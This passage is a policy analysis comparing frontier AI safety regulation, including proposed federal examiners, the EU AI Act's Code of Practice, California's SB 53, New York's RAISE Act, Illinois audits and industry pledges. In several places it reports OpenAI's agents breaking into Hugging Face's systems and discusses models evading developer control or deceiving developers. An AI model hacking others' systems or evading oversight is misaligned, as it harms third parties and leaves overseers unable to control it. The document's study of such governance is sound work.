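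Second, teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The paper points out that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Examiners would have full access to facilities and models, so they could check during development whether a model's safeguards match its hazard level. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept, the examiners would work for the government.

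The third part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to test these systems independently and disclose known risks. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability and penalties if harm resulted. According to the paper, legal protections written for conventional military equipment can currently shield AI companies when their models fail.

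The paper doesn't give the number of levels or the test results that would put a model in each one. It's also unclear whether an examiner could stop a release or only report a problem. The liability rules are for defence work, so a developer that sold the same model only to the public wouldn't face them.

An earlier proposal would leave more of the drafting to companies. In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) suggested that each developer keep its own framework, with the federal government setting binding standards for its contents. Government examiners would check compliance. Private verifiers could help later, once there were enough of them to resist pressure from the companies that pay them.

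Neither plan would easily become law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may find some Republican allies, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Models compared with pathogens and centrifuges

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and count centrifuges, but a general-purpose AI model has no comparable property to measure. Training compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. People find a model's hazards by testing it, and those hazards can grow after release as users build better tools around the model. Even with a threshold it had written itself, OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first public doubts about Astra to a firm classification.

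Regulators of biology already deal with hazards that emerge during research, mostly by reviewing plans in advance and asking scientists to report surprises. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, even to some vaccinated animals. Mousepox is harmless to people, so a list of dangerous human pathogens would not have included it. That is why the 2024 research policy covered the expected results of an experiment as well as the organism.

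Grading is a bigger obstacle. A nuclear operator can lower a building's category by removing material, and everyone can agree on how much is left. A developer can't remove a model's knowledge of pathogens as cleanly, and experts have yet to agree on how to measure some of the dangers that the scale would cover. In June comments on another plan for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the plan's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that didn't exist yet and would take years to develop. By that estimate, a government that published hazard levels in six months would have to leave some of them vague or base them on weak tests.

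Semafor's opinion column *View* argues that there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. It compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe over decades as people learned from mistakes. That is a fair objection to a safety certificate but a weaker one to a hazard scale. Biosafety level 4, for example, sets the precautions a laboratory must take with Ebola without certifying that the virus is safe.

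Defenders of hazard control reply that if a danger appears only in testing, the government can do the testing. Government researchers already crash-test cars. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. His bill would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, extendable once by another 30, and would generally require the developer to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would instead require certain developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy, according to MeriTalk.

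The US government has begun some testing of AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. CBS News found that the separate review process Trump ordered in June does not require the government or the companies to publish results or say who took part.

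These are reasons to doubt the present arrangements more than the principle behind them. The state could pay for better testing, though tests that involve weapons need care. RAND noted that Biden's 2024 memorandum directed officials planning classified chemical and biological evaluations to ensure that the work couldn't be mistaken for weapons development. Deadlines also limit careful testing. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the government didn't finish in time.

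State testing doesn't solve the problem of copying. Stealing a centrifuge leaves a gap and gives the thief only one machine, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make unlimited copies, so no inspector can recall them all. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. RAND's scale has two higher levels for attacks by capable states.

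A government could require this kind of protection while a model is still in training, based on a forecast of its hazard level. To check compliance, it would need people inside the company during training. The resident examiners described in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* could do this, but a review that starts 30 days before release would be too late if someone had already stolen the model.

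## How laws turn frameworks into duties

A legislature that can't yet write a hazard scale for AI can instead require developers to write their own frameworks, follow them, and report serious failures to the government. California, New York and Illinois have done this, and the EU has similar but more detailed requirements. The three states also require developers to publish their frameworks.

Legislators leave the design to developers mainly because developers know the technology best. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the free-market think tank AEI. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law that required the easier biology tests of 2024 would be of little use now, because models soon matched experts on them.

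Making frameworks compulsory also affects companies that would otherwise do less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) finds that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some didn't report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says that much of the law codifies practices major companies already claim to follow, and that this makes competition fairer.

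The approach's slogan is "trust but verify". In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), used the phrase, and the legislature passed SB 53 a few months later.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

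Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Words such as "adequate" and "undue" are imprecise. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, at least until harmonised standards exist. Developers that don't sign have to convince the Commission that they comply in some other way.

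Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer first writes a framework, gives it to the Commission and reviews it at least once a year. The developer then has to consider four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code's list is wider than the one in OpenAI's framework, which has no tracked category for manipulation.

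For each risk, the developer collects existing research, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe it would be. This process is close to the ISO standards. It requires the developer to get from test scores to an estimate of risk, a step that most 2025 company frameworks left unclear. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

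Next the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to define measurable tiers for each risk, based at least partly on capabilities. It also has to explain why a model in a given tier would be acceptable, and allow a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or hold back the release, and then assess the risk again. The developer decides where the tiers fall, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can disagree.

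The developer states which attackers its security protections are meant to stop. These must include outside groups without state backing and the company's own staff. A model is exempt if it is weaker than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Before release, the developer sends the Commission a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

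If something goes wrong, the Code sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm. They run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death; and
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

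The five-day deadline fills a gap in the Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, which fits poorly with the duties on frontier models, and that an incident without physical damage might not need reporting. The Commission's guidelines therefore count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording clearly covers the theft of a model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that breaks into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

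Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to find its own way of showing that it does.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model directly or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

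### California's SB 53

SB 53 classifies developers by computing power and revenue. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and most of the important duties apply only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt from most of the important duties, however capable its model.

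The law is concerned with *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
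- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The threshold for deaths is far below OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of people. The cyber part of the definition is narrower than it looks, because it might not cover an attack with meaningful human involvement, such as a criminal gang closely directing a model as it shuts down a power grid. This is a strange omission for a dual-use capability, since misuse usually involves a person directing the tool.

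California's law excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's weapons advice on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. NIST's baseline for marginal risk, by contrast, includes existing AI models.

#### What a large developer has to do

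A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing capability thresholds for catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
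5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens; and
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

The law requires a company to describe how it handles each item, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify how much third-party testing is enough. A company could arguably satisfy the fifth item by writing that it hires outside testers when it thinks they would help.

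The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken its framework as long as it explains why. If Anthropic's old pledge to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could still have dropped it, but would have had to publish its reasons.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Companies can redact documents to protect trade secrets or public safety,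 but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

#### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

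The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the developer would have nothing to report under this part of the definition until someone was hurt. Loss of control must also cause death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

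These limits mattered in the first major case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered OpenAI's Hugging Face breach below SB 53's reporting threshold. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that Newsom should have signed the original version, SB 1047. A threshold that excludes an AI system breaking into another company is hard to defend as a way to prevent a flood of trivial reports, which is the argument supporters of a high threshold can make.

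Whistleblower protection is stronger, at least as written. A developer can't punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

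However, covered employees are only those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

#### Penalties

A large developer that breaks SB 53's publication, reporting or honesty rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, equal to the maximum California penalty for 600 violations. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may deter large companies more than the penalty does.

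Earlier drafts of the law would have let the attorney general adjust its definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them. If efficient training methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law won't cover those models until legislators vote to change it.

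### New York, Illinois and the auditors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's amended law mostly follows SB 53. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and doesn't count companies that only use or build on other firms' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

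The first difference a developer will notice is the reporting deadline. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes New York's 72-hour limit for safety incidents as much more aggressive than California's. A developer can raise an alarm within three days but can seldom find out what happened by then. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company needed about a week from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. In such cases, the limit would help most if it started when the developer discovered its involvement, since a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know it caused.

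New York also requires large developers to register. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a required share. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. This is closer to registering a business than to licensing a model, but it gives the state a list of developers to monitor.

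The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add detail that California would have to pass through its legislature. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

#### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers must also file disclosure statements with the state, as in New York, and the law bars towns and counties from writing their own AI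 rules.

The main addition in Illinois' SB315 is an annual audit by an independent third party, which large developers will need from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first such requirement in the United States. The auditors check whether companies follow their own safety protocols, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, published shortly before the governor signed the bill. Developers have 72 hours to report critical incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation.

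For example, an auditor in Illinois could find that a developer promised to test whether each new model could help with cyberattacks but skipped the test for one of them. Under SB 53, the public might learn of this only if an employee spoke up or the attorney general asked.

#### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes how the laws work together.

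From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have registered with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would probably impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

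SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of Independent Verification Organizations, which the state credentials. Developers have some reason to use one because an audit can help reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

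### South Korea, and the laws side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns support for the industry, labels for AI-generated content, and "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. A smaller part applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The law gives regulators information about the risks, but the fine would be negligible for a large developer.

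| Law | In force | Which developers | Main duties | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report to the Commission | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
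| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each model; protect whistleblowers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
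| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement and an annual independent audit | 72 hours | $3 million per violation |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026 | At least 10^26 operations, for the safety duties | Manage risks throughout the system's life; send results to the ministry | None fixed in the Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

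More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### Do these laws only enforce what companies choose to write?

Critics say that a law like SB 53 lets companies write their own rules. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check them. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough."

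These laws can also give companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to halt training at a certain threshold can face a penalty if it doesn't, while a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is very hard to breach. A careful lawyer would advise the second wording, and might suggest keeping ambitious promises out of the statutory document. OpenAI already keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for the law. Whether California could enforce the extra practices in the Preparedness Framework would depend on how far the governance document incorporates them. But if OpenAI lied about those practices, it could still breach the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

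The fullest defence of SB 53's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It argues that policymakers who act before they have enough evidence may fix ineffective policies in place, while those who wait for it leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, choose their own practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check the claims.

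Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the matter. One now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic, and an adviser to the project works for OpenAI. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and Singer and colleagues openly acknowledge SB 53's limits. They write that California should go further by finding better ways to evaluate models, gathering more information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

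The argument is convincing about the frameworks themselves. Before SB 53, a developer could keep its safety policy secret or ignore it without legal consequence. Now outsiders can compare companies' thresholds and ask why one is looser than the rest. A legislature that later wants to set a minimum standard will have real examples to work from.

SB 53 is less convincing on incidents. It is meant to gather evidence, but it didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach, which was among the most informative AI safety failures so far. The public learned about the breach because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI and outside researchers published reports. Lowering the law's reporting threshold would fix this while keeping the rest of its approach, and would probably be the most useful single amendment.

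Verification is also weak in California, where the state receives summaries and has no routine means of checking them. Illinois' audits will help, but confirming that a company followed its framework doesn't show that the framework was any good.

The objection has less force in Europe. Article 55 requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its framework contains, and the Commission can reject the developer's reasoning, test the model and order it off the market. But the Commission has no fixed level of acceptable risk against which to judge that reasoning. Much therefore depends on how confident and well staffed its AI Office is.

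ARI's own remedy is the set of binding federal standards proposed in its August blueprint. The blueprint would also give the government confidential information about models that developers use only internally and about the automation of AI research. California may also be moving toward binding standards. On 18 November it published recommendations for new legislation that include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). The legislature would still have to pass any such law.

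### Investigations and the threat of federal pre-emption

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by late November 2026. The closest thing to an enforcement case is in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to compliance with "California laws" in general and doesn't mention SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

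Other authorities are relying on older powers too. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states that has asked OpenAI about the breach, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the industry. A subpoena can obtain far more information than an incident report would have contained, but only after the authorities know that something has happened.

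Congress could also override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage them with Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or withdraw legislation, but the order didn't stop California, New York or Illinois. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. According to JD Supra, that would take further action by federal agencies or a court case.

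Two proposals in Congress would copy much of the state approach while replacing the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would make the three states' rules federal law. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would pre-empt state law on only three specific functions, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. States could still regulate how people deploy AI.

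The FRONTIER Act would also at least partly close SB 53's loophole for well-funded start-ups. It counts a developer as large if it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Such a developer would have to register, publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit.

Neither proposal had become law by late November, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. SB 53 already allows for one by giving way to any federal law that overrides it. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow federal incident rules instead of California's if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

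## The obligations that the frameworks share

A developer that sells one model in Europe, California and New York is subject to several of these frameworks at once. Most of their provisions overlap. The shared ones cover looking for severe misuse, testing the model, adding safeguards, protecting the weights and reporting the results. These provisions range from suggestions in an unfinished draft to legal duties backed by fines.

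### Pledges that companies made together

Some of the shared obligations come from joint pledges. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and four more have joined since. Signatories without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

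Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, a company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It can define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other means. It explains beforehand what it will do if a model reaches one and, in the extreme case, doesn't develop or deploy the model at all. The Commitments also include pledges on securing model weights, letting outsiders report flaws and reporting to the public.

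The Commitments have no penalties. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company frameworks, lists six signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The G7 governments had already agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process. Several of its 11 actions overlap with the Seoul pledge, such as assessing risks before release and investing in security. Others, such as labelling AI-generated content, have little to do with severe misuse. The code is voluntary, so the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to find a way to monitor which developers follow it.

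The OECD created a questionnaire whose first round began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge and to complete the form at least every 12 months.

Version 2.0 came out on 28 May 2026, with different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy them. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. This breadth helps build a common vocabulary for AI risk in general, but it is less useful for comparing how developers guard against biological weapons, since most of these organisations will have little to report on the subject.

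The most recent joint pledge fits on one page. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the four things each company agreed to have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking into computer systems;
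2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work; and
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the six companies didn't promise to set thresholds or to hold back a model they couldn't make safe. But their promise of an outside auditor goes further than anything in the Seoul text.

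The signatories have since agreed on some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that they would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by 31 January.

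#### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a pledge?

The Accord has no penalties either, but it may be enforceable indirectly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeats an argument that making the commitments public could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punish companies that break them. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. A company that falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its safety controls may have deceived its customers, even though no law required it to hire an auditor.

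The FTC could easily establish whether a company had kept a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December. It would be much harder to establish whether the company had kept a promise of "robust" controls, and Cato asks which agency or document would determine that. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to influence customers.

A developer that never signed the Accord has made no commitments under it. Cato also worries that the government could do too much. The Accord doesn't specify what sanctions officials may use or whether a good audit protects a company from them, which gives the executive wide latitude. For now, too little enforcement seems more likely. Trump has described the Accord as self-policing, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials who lead the administration's AI task force.

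The same legal reasoning applies to any public promise, including a company's own frontier safety framework. A voluntary policy may therefore be easier to enforce than it looks, if its promises are specific enough for someone to show that the company broke them.

### What the company policies have in common

The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies on nine elements. METR found that all 12 include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. The exception is the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company.

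Nine policies set capability thresholds, nine set a schedule for testing, and nine set conditions for withholding a release. Eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the developer to tests that draw out everything a model can do.

Halting development and thorough testing are the least common elements, probably because a halt could delay a company by months and thorough tests are more likely to turn up a reason for one.

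Six of the policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. Cohere's policy contains only four. It concentrates on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs, so Cohere may see less need to plan for a catastrophe.

METR counted whether each element was present, not how much a company had promised. Microsoft and Meta, for example, both count as protecting model weights. For a high-risk model, Microsoft promises to encrypt the weights and protect them against most cybercrime groups and insiders. At its highest level of risk, Meta promises to protect against theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a phrase a company could use to justify quite weak security.

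METR also based its figures on version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, so a new count of the policies with conditions for halting development might be seven.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a February 2025 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain. It divides the practices into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

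METR's elements fit this scheme fairly well. Thresholds and tests are part of assessment, safeguards and security part of mitigation, and accountability and updates part of governance. The agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both surveys drew on the companies' own thinking and could both be missing a duty that no company had thought of.

### How binding each duty is

The table below compares nine duties across five kinds of instrument. A duty marked "Required" is binding through the company's own promise in the first column, through its signature in the EU Code column, and through law in the SB 53 column. In the SB 53 column, "own terms" means the developer chooses its approach but must publish a description of it and follow it.

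The ISO column covers the advice in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, not the certifiable requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST column combines AI 800-1, the draft on misuse, with the general AI Risk Management Framework. The numbers in the company column are METR's counts out of 12.

| Duty | Company policy | ISO standard | NIST guidance | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee severe misuse | Required (9 set capability thresholds) | Recommended, as part of identifying any risk | Recommended | Required | Required, own terms |
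| Test before release | Required (9 have a schedule) | Recommended, as risk analysis by any suitable method | Recommended | Required | Required, own terms |
| Apply safeguards | Required (12) | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Required, own terms |
| Protect model weights | Required (11) | Absent | Recommended | Required, unless a more capable model's weights are already public | Required, own terms |
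| Name a responsible person | Required (12 have some form of accountability) | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Absent, though the developer must describe its internal governance |
| Report incidents | Absent from most | Absent | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Admit outside review | Recommended in most | Absent | Recommended | Required, with exceptions | Required, own terms |
| Publish | Required for the policy; varies for test results | Absent | Recommended | Required for summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | Required |
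| Update | Required (12) | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Required |

Two of the company cells are rougher than the rest. METR didn't count incident reporting, but Ziosi and colleagues found it in only two of the five company frameworks they compared. METR found that companies mostly said they intended to explore outside review, which is closer to a recommendation than a promise. Six companies have now promised in the Accord to hire an auditor.

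Four duties appear in every column: foreseeing misuse, testing, applying safeguards and updating. A developer can do all four alone. Most of the gaps are in duties that give outsiders information or access, namely reporting incidents, admitting reviewers and publishing. These duties would also let outsiders check whether the developer had done the other four properly.

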